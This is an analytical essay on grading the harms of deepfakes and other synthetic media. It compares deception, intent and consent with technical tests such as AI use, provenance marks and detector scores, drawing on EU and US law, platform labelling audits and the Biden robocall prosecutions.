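# Deception, intent and consent as criteria for grading the harms of synthetic media

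## Forgery, impersonation, parody and satire, and what grading a harm means

Synthetic media is image, audio or video that someone has generated or materially altered with software. A deepfake is synthetic media realistic enough to pass as a genuine recording. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) traces the word to a Reddit user who in 2017 put celebrities' faces on the bodies of actors in pornographic films. The word now also covers cloned voices, still images and invented scenes. *Deepfake Defences*, a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, covers deepfakes of fictional characters and of staged events with no people in them.

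Writers disagree about whether a "deepfake" must be made with artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act covers only content that AI has generated or manipulated, and only if it "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Meneses (2024), in *Seeking to define deepfakes from U.S. state laws*, also limits the word to AI. Meneses calls a 2019 video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem drunk a "cheapfake" because its editor used simpler tools. This narrow sense is a drawback for anyone asking whether AI should affect the grade, because it settles the question by definition. The broad sense, which covers content made with any tool, includes a great deal of harmless work. Meneses cites the objection that a 2018 US federal bill, which named no technology, would have covered computer-generated imagery in films.

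The same tools have harmless and harmful uses. Film studios make actors look younger, and hobbyists have put Nicolas Cage's face into films he never appeared in. *Deepfake-induced harm and AI accountability* discusses a January 2024 case in Hong Kong in which fraudsters used deepfakes to impersonate a company's senior executives. Finlay (2025) reports in *That's not me* that in early 2025, fake explicit images of 60 female students from one Melbourne high school circulated in their school and community.

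The academic literature shows the same overlap, though far more papers describe deceptive uses than non-deceptive ones. In *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025) used a language model to sort the definitions in 826 papers, and checked by hand the 120 cases in which the model's reasoning and answer disagreed. Of the 659 papers that offered a definition, 624 described deceptive uses and 110 described non-deceptive ones such as research and entertainment; some described both. The transfer of a person's whole identity onto someone else was tied to deception in 470 papers and to honest purposes in 28. These counts measure what scholars write about, not how often people use the tools well or badly.

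### Four older kinds of imitation

Forgery means making a false document or record that passes as genuine, with intent to defraud or injure. The record is false because it misrepresents its origin, so lies in a genuine letter don't make it a forgery. A letter can be forged even if every statement in it is accurate, if a stranger signed it in the supposed author's name. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2026) similarly distinguishes a recording's authenticity, which concerns its source and how it was made, from its truthfulness, which concerns its facts. A forger wrongs the people who rely on the record, and usually also the person whose signature, face or voice it carries.

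Impersonation means passing oneself off as another person or office, or passing off a message as theirs. It doesn't require a document; a phone call in a cloned voice is enough. The impersonator wrongs both the listener and the person imitated. Impersonating a judge or a tax office also harms the public, which needs to be able to trust official messages. The deception fails if the audience notices it. Many impersonators also commit fraud, which is a deliberate falsehood that a victim relies on and loses something as a result, but a hoaxer who causes no loss is still an impersonator.

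Parody imitates a work or person to comment on it, and the parodist wants the audience to recognise the imitation. A parody video of a prime minister contains words that the prime minister never spoke, but viewers who understand what they are watching form no false belief. Such a video ordinarily wrongs nobody, though its target may feel mocked. A parody that no one recognises fails as parody and may affect its audience exactly as a forgery would.

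Satire uses ridicule to criticise people, politics or society. It need not imitate its target, so a sketch about an invented ministry can be satire without using any real face or voice. Satire often exaggerates to the point of being literally false, and the satirist expects the audience to recognise this, though with deadpan satire they may take longer to do so. Like parody, it ordinarily wrongs nobody, even when it stings. The AI Act allows a less intrusive disclosure for satirical deepfakes, but the European Commission limits this to cases where the satire is evident to the people who see it. For example, a manipulated image that plainly mocks a politician's policies qualifies, but an image of celebrities doing things that never happened does not if it has no satirical or fictional purpose.

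Intimate deepfakes, meaning sexual or nude synthetic images of real people made or shared without their consent, fit none of the four categories well. The maker may tell every viewer that the image is fake, send no message in the victim's name and comment on nothing. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, places the central harm in making and circulating such images without consent, not in any viewer's mistaken belief. The older categories depend heavily on what the audience believes, but grading the harm of these images requires asking whether the person shown consented.

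### Grading, and who does it

A ban divides items into lawful and unlawful, while grading ranks them by seriousness so that the response can range from a label through removal and damages to prison. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 35* (2025) does both. It creates a crime called digital forgery and, under the heading "Grading", makes it a first-degree misdemeanour. The same synthetic recording can lead to a third-degree felony, a more serious class of crime, if the offender takes part in a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal.

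Prosecutors choose whether to charge someone and with what, within limits that legislators set. Pennsylvania's attorney general has brought felony charges against several people under a separate state law on AI-generated sexual images, according to the Pennsylvania Office of School Climate and Well-Being. By contrast, Finlay reports that a teenage boy in Melbourne who made and spread fake nude photographs of 50 female students received a warning.

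Judges grade the individual offence. For voyeurism, which includes secretly recording someone in a private act, the Sentencing Council for England and Wales sorts cases into three categories, depending on whether they involve both raised harm and raised culpability, only one of them, or neither. Harm counts as raised when other people can view the images. After the U.S. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against intimate deepfakes in 2025, American sentencing officials sought public comment on whether sharing them belonged with harassment, blackmail or sending obscene material to minors, CyberScoop reported. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Proposed 2025-2026 Amendments Published December 2025* (2025) then proposed changes to the guideline on threats and harassment.

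Platforms grade an item by choosing whether to leave it alone, label it or remove it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, advised the company to stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule and to label it instead. Regulators grade whole classes of items. The AI Act, for example, has an ordinary disclosure requirement and a lighter one. AI companies have to rate a deepfake before it exists, because they decide which requests their tools will refuse.

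Harms are hard to rank because it is possible to wrong people without harming them. A trespasser who crosses a garden and damages nothing still wrongs the owner. Kirkpatrick applies this comparison to a thought experiment that Öhman published in 2020, in which someone makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman and neither she nor anyone else can ever learn of it. She does not lose her job, reputation or peace of mind, but Kirkpatrick holds that the maker has wronged her by usurping her authority over her own image. Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will not share this intuition and that neither side can persuade the other. A grader would have to count violated rights as well as damage to score this case above zero.

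### Three questions about three parties

Deception, intent and consent each concern a different party. Deception concerns whether the audience would take the item for authentic. Intent concerns what the maker or sharer wanted, knew or ignored. Consent concerns whether the depicted person agreed to have their face, body or voice shown or imitated. The European Commission explicitly separates the first two, saying that an item can count as a deepfake under the AI Act even if the person who published it did not intend to deceive anyone.

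The answers depend on different people, so one item can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a man makes a video in which his neighbour, a town councillor, announces that the town will fill in its swimming pool. He shows it at a birthday party, where every guest knows that he made it. A week before the council votes on the pool, one guest posts the same file on the town's community page without comment, hoping to turn residents against her, and many of them believe it. Later, council staff clone the councillor's voice with her written permission and use it to phone residents with the pool's opening hours, without mentioning that the voice is synthetic.

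| Use | Deception (audience) | Intent (maker or sharer) | Consent (councillor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday party | None | To amuse | No |
| Community page | Residents believe the announcement | To damage her | No |
| Phone message | Residents believe she is speaking; the hours are correct | To inform | Yes |

The same file was used at the party and on the community page, so any test based only on the file must grade both uses the same. Consent doesn't separate them either, because the councillor agreed to neither use. Deception does, but it also counts against the phone message, which gave residents accurate information. Intent differs in all three cases, but it is the hardest to establish, because the guest can say he thought everyone would get the joke. Pennsylvania's legislators required all three elements for digital forgery, which defines the crime narrowly but leaves open how to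 rank an item that fails only one or two of the tests.

### The technical alternative

Some rules instead depend on technical features: whether the maker used AI, how realistic the result is, and whether it carries a label or a provenance mark (machine-readable metadata or a watermark that records how the file was made). These rules are practical because software can inspect a file at upload without questioning the maker or finding the person shown, and the same rule applies to everyone. The AI Act, for example, requires providers of AI tools to mark synthetic output as artificial whatever it depicts, with exceptions such as routine editing.

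The European Commission does not treat the mark as a measure of seriousness, however. Its guidelines advise that a label should not affect whether an item is illegal, and give the example of a labelled deepfake that may be child sexual abuse material. Photorealism makes an item more likely to count as a deepfake but is not decisive. George (2024), writing on defamation, argues that viewers who know an image is synthetic know only how it was made, which does little to undo the damage to the reputation of the person shown. The Oversight Board objected to a Meta rule that covered only AI-made video, because people can mislead viewers just as well with footage altered by ordinary means, for instance on a phone.

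Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, frame the same choice as one between process-based labels, which tell viewers how an item was made, and harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead them. In two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans, each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading, with or without a label. In the first experiment, a label reading "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and one reading "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that combined the AI disclosure with a warning lowered belief by 0.34. These effects are modest, and an AI label alone had little effect on people's stated willingness to share or like the post. Because every image was misleading, the experiments cannot show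 how an AI label affects belief in a post with an honest image. Earlier research cited in the paper found that an AI label reduced belief in true and false news headlines alike.

Four standards matter most in comparing the legal questions with the technical features. A good basis for grading separates grave cases from trivial ones, which in the swimming-pool example means ranking the smear on the community page above the joke at the party. It allows consistent application, so that two moderators or two judges given the same facts reach the same grade. It works before harm occurs, since nobody can recall an intimate image once it has spread through a school. And it survives legal challenge. In the United States, a law that restricts speech because of its content generally faces strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a compelling aim and the least restrictive means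 of achieving it. A law that punishes the joke along with the smear would have difficulty meeting the second requirement.

No single basis for grading is likely to be best on all four standards. Technical features allow early action and, if detection is reliable, consistent results, but they cannot distinguish between two uses of the same video. Intent tends to distinguish between such uses but is harder to judge early or consistently. The weight given to each standard also depends on who is grading. A judge acts after the event and can question witnesses and a defendant, so a slow test that separates cases well is workable. A platform has a file, a caption and perhaps a few seconds, and an AI company has only what a stranger has typed.

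## Grading by how the media was made

A platform could grade an upload in seconds if the grade depended only on how someone made the file. The grade could be based on any of five technical features, including the score from a detector, software that estimates whether a file is synthetic. Each feature implies its own scale of seriousness.

| Feature | What the grader measures | Grade that would follow |
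|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Whether an AI system generated or altered the file | AI-made items rank above items made with ordinary tools |
| Type and extent of manipulation | Whether the maker retouched a recording, swapped a face, cloned a voice or invented a scene | Heavier alteration ranks higher |
| Realism | How closely the item resembles a genuine recording | Photorealistic items rank above obvious fakes |
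| Provenance mark | Whether the file carries metadata or a watermark that records its origin | Unmarked synthetic items rank above marked ones |
| Detector score | How likely the software rates the file to be synthetic | Higher scores rank higher |

Software can quickly check features of how an item was made when it is uploaded. These features don't depend on whom the item mocks, so a fake speech by a minister and one by an opposition leader are treated the same. AI companies can act even earlier by marking a file when their system generates it, before anyone has been harmed. Origin also matters to the legal questions, because an investigator who wants to know whether a recording misled its audience must first find out whether it is genuine. If a mark survives, the investigator can use it to check this with little effort.

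### The European marking duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which requires providers of AI tools to mark their output, has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers text, audio, images and video, and also requires providers to give people a way to detect the mark. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline that has just passed.

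The marking and detection methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Robust means that detection still works after ordinary changes to a file or deliberate attacks. The European Commission lets providers choose their techniques, but a voluntary code of practice is stricter. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, signatories must generally use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark for content that people share online. The two layers fail in different ways, because metadata sits alongside the picture or sound in the file, where ordinary processing can discard it, while a watermark is part of the picture or sound itself.

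The mark shows only that an AI system produced or altered the file. The European Commission's guidelines explain that the marking duty concerns how the content came about, not who created it, and advise providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose. The mark gives a grader no information about the maker's purpose or whether the person shown agreed, so a holiday advert and a fake confession from the same tool can carry identical marks.

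The Act does take some account of how much the media was altered, because it exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the original. The Commission's examples show that the share of the image changed does not decide whether an edit is substantial. Turning a colour photograph black and white changes the whole image, yet it counts as a minor edit. Removing one person from a crowd may change only a small part of the image, but the provider's system must mark the result if the removal changes what the picture means. Software can measure the size of a change much more easily than it can detect a change in meaning.

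Synthetic voices raise the same difficulty. The Commission's guidelines require a mark on realistic speech synthesised in a specific person's voice, but exempt customised synthetic voices that help people with disabilities communicate, because these only transform what the user really wants to say. The technology may be the same in both cases, but the exemption depends on whether the message is authentic, which nobody can tell from the audio.

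### Statutes that name a technique

Some legislators have written the technique into the definition of the offence. Hawaii did this in its 2024 election law, which a federal court struck down in January 2026, according to Recording Law's *Hawaii AI Laws and Regulation* (2026). The law defined materially deceptive media as an advertisement that shows people saying or doing things they did not, in a way that would convince a reasonable viewer or listener, and that also meets a condition about how it was made.

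The text on FindLaw lists three ways to meet this condition. The first is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, or a similar technique that translates one image into another. The others are artificial intelligence and "digital technology". The image-translation wording suits the face-swapping tools of the late 2010s, but it fits poorly with newer tools that produce a picture from a written description, without a source image. "Digital technology" covers those newer tools, but nearly all advertisements now involve it, so the condition excludes very little. A separate bill before the Hawaii State Legislature in 2024 also listed adversarial networks and then added "other digital technology".

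The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, takes the opposite approach. It lists prominent markings on deceptive generated or manipulated media as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks to society, and it doesn't specify which tools the media must be made with. Its wording closely resembles the AI Act's definition of a deepfake but leaves out the reference to AI. It could therefore cover a composite photograph made by hand in ordinary editing software, which the AI Act's definition would not.

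| Law | How it describes the technique | Does it cover the composite? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Content that an AI system generated or manipulated | No |
| Hawaii's 2024 election law | Image-translation networks, AI or "digital technology" | Yes, if it is an advertisement and meets the other conditions |
| Digital Services Act | "Generated or manipulated", with no tool named | Yes, if it falsely appears authentic |

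Critics of the 2018 US bill objected that its neutral wording also covered film effects. The Digital Services Act avoids this objection because it covers only items that falsely appear authentic. This requirement limits the Act's scope, as a list of techniques was meant to do. Neutral wording is also easier to apply to a finished file. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study platform labels, partly because people can no longer reliably tell which advanced technique produced an image.

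### How marks and labels fare on platforms

Rijsbosch and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. At the end of August 2026 they searched each platform for 20 keywords, 15 on subjects with a risk of public harm, such as floods, war and Trump, and five on AI itself. After filtering, they had 10,722 posts. Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500, divided equally among the platforms, and applied the European Commission's criteria from the viewpoint of someone with limited digital skills who sees a post once.

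The reviewers judged that 177 of the 500 posts contained generated or manipulated media and 75 were deepfakes. Of the 43 deepfakes found through the risk keywords, 14 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views where view counts were available. The sample of 43 is small, and the reviewers probably missed some skilled fakes because they classed a post as synthetic only when they saw clear signs. Five posts they had judged genuine or unclear carried an AI label.

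The authors also tested the platforms' automatic labelling. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten popular AI tools for realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and got 17 files, 15 of which carried detectable signs of their AI origin. They uploaded the files wherever the format allowed, making 59 uploads in total. When they checked a day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the uploads (61%).

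| Platform | Uploads labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |

These rates are better than those in an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which Instagram labelled 14% of uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube roughly half. The two tests used different sets of AI tools, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress. Most of the files had marks, so missing marks are not the main reason for the remaining gap. Some platforms failed to label files from other companies' tools even though the files carried standard signals.

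When the authors downloaded their own posts again, the platforms had stripped most of the original marks. The signals that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools can read generally survived. TikTok consistently added its own marks, but the other platforms largely did not. Someone who saves a video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore share an unmarked copy without having removed any marks.

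This undermines any grade based on the mark. A grader who treated unmarked synthetic files as more serious would penalise users for what a platform's software had done. Treating an unmarked file as probably genuine would be a worse mistake, since anyone who wants to deceive has an obvious reason to remove the mark. Posts found with the AI keywords were labelled much more often than those found with the risk keywords. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest, but could not confirm, that people who mention AI in their captions may also disclose it more often and remove marks less often, which would mean that labelling works best for media whose makers cooperate.

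### What detectors achieve

If no mark survives, a platform can use a detector, which looks for traces of generation in the image or sound. Researchers usually report a detector's performance as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

Detectors do very well on long-used research collections and much worse on new material. *DF26* (2026), a test built from recent AI video, includes two detectors that track changes from frame to frame. They scored 94.3% and 92.3% on an established benchmark but 49.8% and 63.1% on the new videos. The test used the publicly available versions without retraining them, so retraining might recover some of the loss. Both people and detectors found it harder to spot clips that open-source tools had animated from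 a still image than clips generated from text. This is worrying for anyone whose photograph is online, because these tools need only a still photograph to start from.

The fall is sometimes smaller. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, reports an AUC for one detector of about 99% on controlled collections and 80–81% on videos gathered from the internet. Fakes from social media are harder still to detect. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a collection of deepfakes that people shared in 2024, on which open-source detectors lost about half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (2026) reports that commercial products did much worse on such material than their vendors' marketing had suggested.

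The benchmarks may be part of the explanation. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress to shortcut learning, in which a detector learns incidental quirks of a dataset instead of general signs of forgery. Such a detector has few useful cues for spotting fakes made with a different tool. People can also evade detection deliberately, and simple changes to image quality are enough to defeat most open-source detectors.

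For a platform, the number of false alarms matters as much as the AUC. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested twelve detectors on 10,000 recent images, of which 6,390 were fake. Their AUCs ranged from 42% to 62%, and five did worse than chance, tending to score genuine images higher than fakes. With each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine images, none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes.

If a platform received a million images, 10,000 of them synthetic, a detector performing at that best level would correctly flag 1,350 synthetic images and wrongly flag 49,500 genuine ones. Fewer than 3% of the flagged images would be synthetic, so no platform could sensibly remove or even label images on that basis.

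Even a perfect detector would be a poor guide to how harmful a file is, because its score measures how likely the file is to be synthetic. A harmless cartoon could score near the top. Existing detectors are imperfect and may well give the lowest scores to the most convincing forgeries, which are the most likely to mislead people. YouTube is somewhat cautious with the results of the internal detection system it introduced in May 2026. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, creators can remove labels that this system applies, but not those based on a more reliable signal.

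### The same technique with different harm

Better marks and detectors would not help a grader tell two uses of one technique apart.

The research literature already treats technique and purpose separately. In their review of definitions of "deepfake", Liu and colleagues classified each one by how the new content relates to the original person, how much the maker changes, and whether the purpose is deceptive. Of the 659 papers with a definition, 628 covered transferring one person's identity to another, 60 covered altering a person's own features, and 39 covered creating an entirely artificial person. Liu and colleagues describe both deceptive uses and honest ones, such as teachers bringing historical figures to life and social scientists varying the apparent background of a face to study discrimination. A fraudster could use similar tools to invent a trustworthy-looking investment adviser.

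Romero-Moreno (2025), in *Deepfake detection in generative AI*, mentions the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, whose makers covered the faces of LGBTQ+ activists with synthetic ones to protect them from persecution. Thieves also used synthetic faces in the 2024 Hong Kong video-call fraud, and Romero-Moreno puts the loss at $25.6 million. A scale based on AI use, type of manipulation and realism would put the two cases close together, and might rank the film as more harmful if its effects were more realistic.

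### Different techniques with the same harm

The editor of the 2019 Pelosi video slowed down genuine footage, which made her speech sound slurred. If someone had generated the same slurred speech with a voice-cloning tool and viewers had found it equally believable, the damage to Pelosi and to the viewers would have been the same. Yet the AI Act's marking duty would apply only to the cloned version. The Digital Services Act's technology-neutral wording could cover both.

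Some misleading posts involve no manipulation. A genuine video of last year's flood, posted as if it showed today's, would score zero on every feature in the first table but could still send people fleeing along the wrong road. Rijsbosch and colleagues found plenty of content that did not meet the criteria for a deepfake but could still do harm, such as openly stylised depictions of politicians.

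Intimate deepfakes are the hardest case for technical grading, because obvious fakery may do little to reduce the harm. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) examine software that lets people without technical skills make sexual images of real adults. The results often look fake, and many carry a watermark or the words "AI-generated", so a grader relying on realism and marking would rate their harm as low. Ding and Suresh argue that the people shown still suffer mental and physical harm, lost reputation and financial cost, and that the abuse drives women and minorities out of online life. They also cite a study in which people judged pornographic deepfakes no less wrong when they were labelled as fictional.

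Ding and Suresh accept that marks and labels suit political deepfakes and cloned voices, where the harm depends on whether people can detect the fake. Limiting the technical approach to such cases is sensible.

The EU's newest rule on such images combines technical criteria with a test of consent. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Suppliers break the rule if their system's purpose is to make such material, or if it can readily do so and lacks adequate safeguards. Users break it only if they use a system for that purpose. A prohibited image may look exactly the same as one that is permitted because the person consented. Because the ban covers only realistic material, it may exclude some of the crude images that Ding and Suresh describe. It also excludes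 sexual composites made by hand, however convincing, though national criminal law may still apply to them.

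## Forgery, impersonation and fraud law applied to deepfakes

Forgery, impersonation and fraud were offences long before image-generating software existed, and most of the statutes that define them don't specify a technique. To convict, a prosecutor has to prove each of the separate facts, called elements, that make up the offence. If one element is missing, the defendant is not guilty, however much damage the deepfake did. The elements therefore determine which deepfakes these laws can grade.

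### Forgery

In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981* has three elements:

1. The defendant made a false instrument.
2. The defendant intended that someone would use it to make another person accept it as genuine.
3. The defendant intended that person, as a result, to do or not do something to their own or anyone else's prejudice, meaning detriment.

The offence is complete as soon as the forger has made the instrument with the required intentions, even if nobody ever sees it. Forging a document rarely brings any advantage in itself, as the textbook chapter *Forgery* points out, so what the forger plans to do with it matters more than its existence.

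An instrument can be any document, or any disc, tape, sound track or other device that stores information. According to the chapter *Forgery and related offences*, Parliament chose this definition over a proposal from the Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, to limit the offence to written instruments. A saved video or voicemail therefore qualifies, but a voice cloned live during a phone call might not. In *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a computer had not "recorded or stored" a password that it kept only while checking it.

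Under section 9, an instrument is false only if it misrepresents who made or altered it, who authorised this, or when, where or in what circumstances this was done. The truth of its other contents does not matter, so a genuine document that contains lies is not a forgery.

A cloned voicemail fits the list easily because it purports to come from a speaker who never made it. A fake hidden-camera film of a councillor taking a bribe is harder to fit, since it does not purport to be the councillor's own work and may name no maker. It would have to qualify as an instrument that purports to have been made in circumstances in which it was not made.

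The English courts have read that clause fairly broadly. In *R v Donnelly* (1984), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a jeweller's shop manager who had signed a valuation of jewellery that did not exist. The LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference (No.1 of 2000) sub nom R v JT* (2000), a case note from a London solicitors' association, describes a later ruling on the sheets that record a lorry driver's hours. The court held that an instrument is false if certain circumstances had to exist before it could be made, and they did not.

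A real film of a bribe can be made only if a bribe takes place in front of a camera, so the same reasoning should cover a generated one. A defendant could reply that the bribe is part of the film's contents, and that false contents do not make a forgery. This reply works for a written report, which anyone can produce even if the event never happened, but it is much weaker for a recording, whose value as evidence depends on a camera having been present at the event.

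The prejudice requirement excludes more deepfakes than the definition of falsity does. Under section 10, the act the forger intends to induce must make someone lose property or a chance to earn or gain money, give someone else a chance to earn or gain money from the victim, or result from a person accepting the instrument while performing a duty. A fake film intended to get a teacher dismissed would qualify because she would lose her pay, but one made only to humiliate her would not. The Act also treats fooling a machine like fooling a person, so a synthetic face that passes a bank's automated identity check can count.

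The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislators, defines the intent required for forgery more broadly. It requires a purpose to "defraud or injure anyone", or knowledge that one is helping somebody else to do so, and the injury need not be financial. It defines "writing" to include any method of recording information. A writing is forged if it purports to be the act of someone who did not authorise it, to have been made at a different time or place, or to copy an original that never existed.

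The two texts also grade forgery differently. The English Act sets a maximum of ten years for forging any instrument and leaves the sentence within that limit to the judge. The Code grades forgeries by the kind of document: forged money, securities and other government instruments are second-degree felonies, forged wills, deeds and contracts are third-degree felonies, and all other forgeries are misdemeanours. Under the Code, a fake confession video would therefore be a less serious offence than a forged lease, even if the video ruined someone's life.

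### Impersonation

Section 912 of title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to pretend to be a federal officer or employee and then either act as one or demand or obtain money, a document or anything else of value. The maximum prison sentence is three years. Cloning a tax inspector's voice to amuse friends is not an offence under this section, but using the clone to order a taxpayer to hand over bank records is, even if the taxpayer refuses.

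No comparable federal statute protects private people in general, so much of their protection comes from state law. California's Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to impersonate a real person online or by other electronic means, knowingly and without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The impersonation must be credible, meaning that another person would reasonably believe it or did believe it, which excludes obvious parody. The maximum sentence is one year in jail, so California punishes even the worst electronic impersonation much less severely than serious fraud.

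The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has a civil rule against impersonating a government body or business. The rule has been in force since April 2024 and allows the agency to seek refunds and penalties. When the agency finalized the rule in February 2024, it proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, citing AI-generated deepfakes as one reason. It also sought comment on whether to hold companies liable for supplying tools that they know, or should know, impersonators are using.

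The extension of the FTC's impersonation rule to individuals appears to have stalled. The timeline in *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, by the advocacy group Truth in Advertising, ends with an informal hearing on 17 January 2025. The existing rule covers a caller who clones a bank employee's voice to sell a fake investment, because he is impersonating a business. It does not cover a caller who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money, unless he also poses as a law firm or a court. Both callers could still be guilty of fraud.

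### Fraud

The *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a penalty decision by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, lists five elements of common-law fraud. The defendant must have made a false representation about a material fact, known it was false and intended to deceive, and someone must have acted in reliance on it. A victim who sues must also show a resulting loss.

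Modern criminal fraud statutes do not require that anyone rely on the deception or lose anything by it. American prosecutors can charge wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, for a scheme to obtain money or property by deception over an electronic network, whether or not it succeeds. England's Fraud Act 2006 requires a dishonest false representation made in order to gain money or property or to cause someone else to lose it, but nobody has to believe the representation. Reliance and loss still affect compensation and the length of the sentence. Both statutes still require an aim involving money or property.

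### Why a lie alone is not a crime in the United States

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who had received the Medal of Honor, though he had never served. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, whatever the speaker's purpose. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three.

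Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, refused to exclude false statements from First Amendment protection merely because they are false. He reasoned that laws against fraud, perjury and impersonating an officer remain valid because they punish falsehoods that cause a recognised harm, such as financial loss or damage to the workings of government. The Stolen Valor Act covered even a boast that deceived nobody and gained the speaker nothing. The government could also have published a list of genuine medal recipients without restricting speech.

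Justices Breyer and Kagan applied a less demanding test and reached the same result. Breyer observed that valid laws against lying usually require proof of specific harm to identifiable victims, or apply only where such harm is likely. The three dissenters thought that lies about medals did real harm and had no value worth protecting. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower Act that applies only if the speaker intends to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

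An American law against making any false recording of a real person would have the same weakness as the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which the Supreme Court struck down in *United States v. Alvarez*. It would not require elements such as intent to defraud, which make forgery and fraud slow to prove but also protect those laws from First Amendment challenges. No opinion in *Alvarez* won a majority, so it remains unclear how strictly courts should examine a law against lies that threaten harms other than financial loss.

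### The Biden robocalls

The case of Steve Kramer, a political consultant, tested several of these laws. According to the FCC, he wrote a script for President Joe Biden's voice, included Biden's favourite word "malarkey", and paid an acquaintance $150 to produce the audio with voice-cloning software. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, a calling company played it in 9,581 calls to potential voters. The message told them to "save your vote for the November election". The caller ID showed the number of a former state party chair who was leading a write-in campaign for Biden.

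Forgery fits only in part. The recording was false about its origin, and Kramer wanted listeners to take it for genuine. But a voter who stays at home loses no property or pay and breaches no duty, so the English element of prejudice is missing. The word "injure" in the Model Penal Code might cover a lost vote, but the offence would be only a misdemeanour. Wire fraud does not apply because Kramer was not trying to get the voters' money or property. Section 912 also fits poorly, because the recording contained party advice and did not exercise the powers of the presidency.

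New Hampshire prosecutors used the state's election laws against the consultant behind the fake Biden robocalls. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) lists 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. Each felony carried up to seven years in prison, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025).

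Kramer admitted arranging the calls and testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary, so it was a meaningless straw poll that the voter suppression law did not cover. They also argued that the message never named Biden and that he was not a declared candidate. In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Juries do not give reasons, so it is unclear whether the jurors accepted his account of his motive or found that the elements of the offences were not met.

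The federal proceedings turned on different facts.

| Proceeding | What had to be shown | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FCC penalty, September 2024 | Knowing use of a false caller ID, with intent to defraud or cause harm | $6 million |
| State criminal trial, June 2025 | Voter suppression or impersonation of a candidate, beyond reasonable doubt | Acquittal on all 22 counts |
| Federal civil suit, November 2025 | Attempted voter intimidation, artificial-voice calls without consent, and breaches of two state laws on political calls, on the balance of probabilities | $7,500 to each of three voters, and an injunction |

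The FCC's fine punished the false caller ID rather than the synthetic voice, as Cooley's *FCC proposes big fines for robocall violations* (2024) explains. Kramer had told investigators that he chose a New Hampshire number because people were more likely to answer it, which made it easy to establish that he acted knowingly. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence that he intended to deceive. It did not have to show that any voter stayed at home, because the Truth in Caller ID Act requires an intent to defraud, not a successful fraud.

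The FCC calculated the fine by charging $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it verified, then doubling the total because the conduct was egregious. The same formula applied to all 9,581 calls would have produced a fine of about $19 million.

The civil award was even less connected to loss. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) records that all three voters recognised the call as fake and voted anyway. A magistrate judge still recommended $2,500 for each of them under federal and state law, and tripled it because Kramer had acted knowingly. A judge approved this in the court's *Order* (2025). The federal part of the award depended on the consent of the people who received the calls, not on Biden's consent to the use of his voice.

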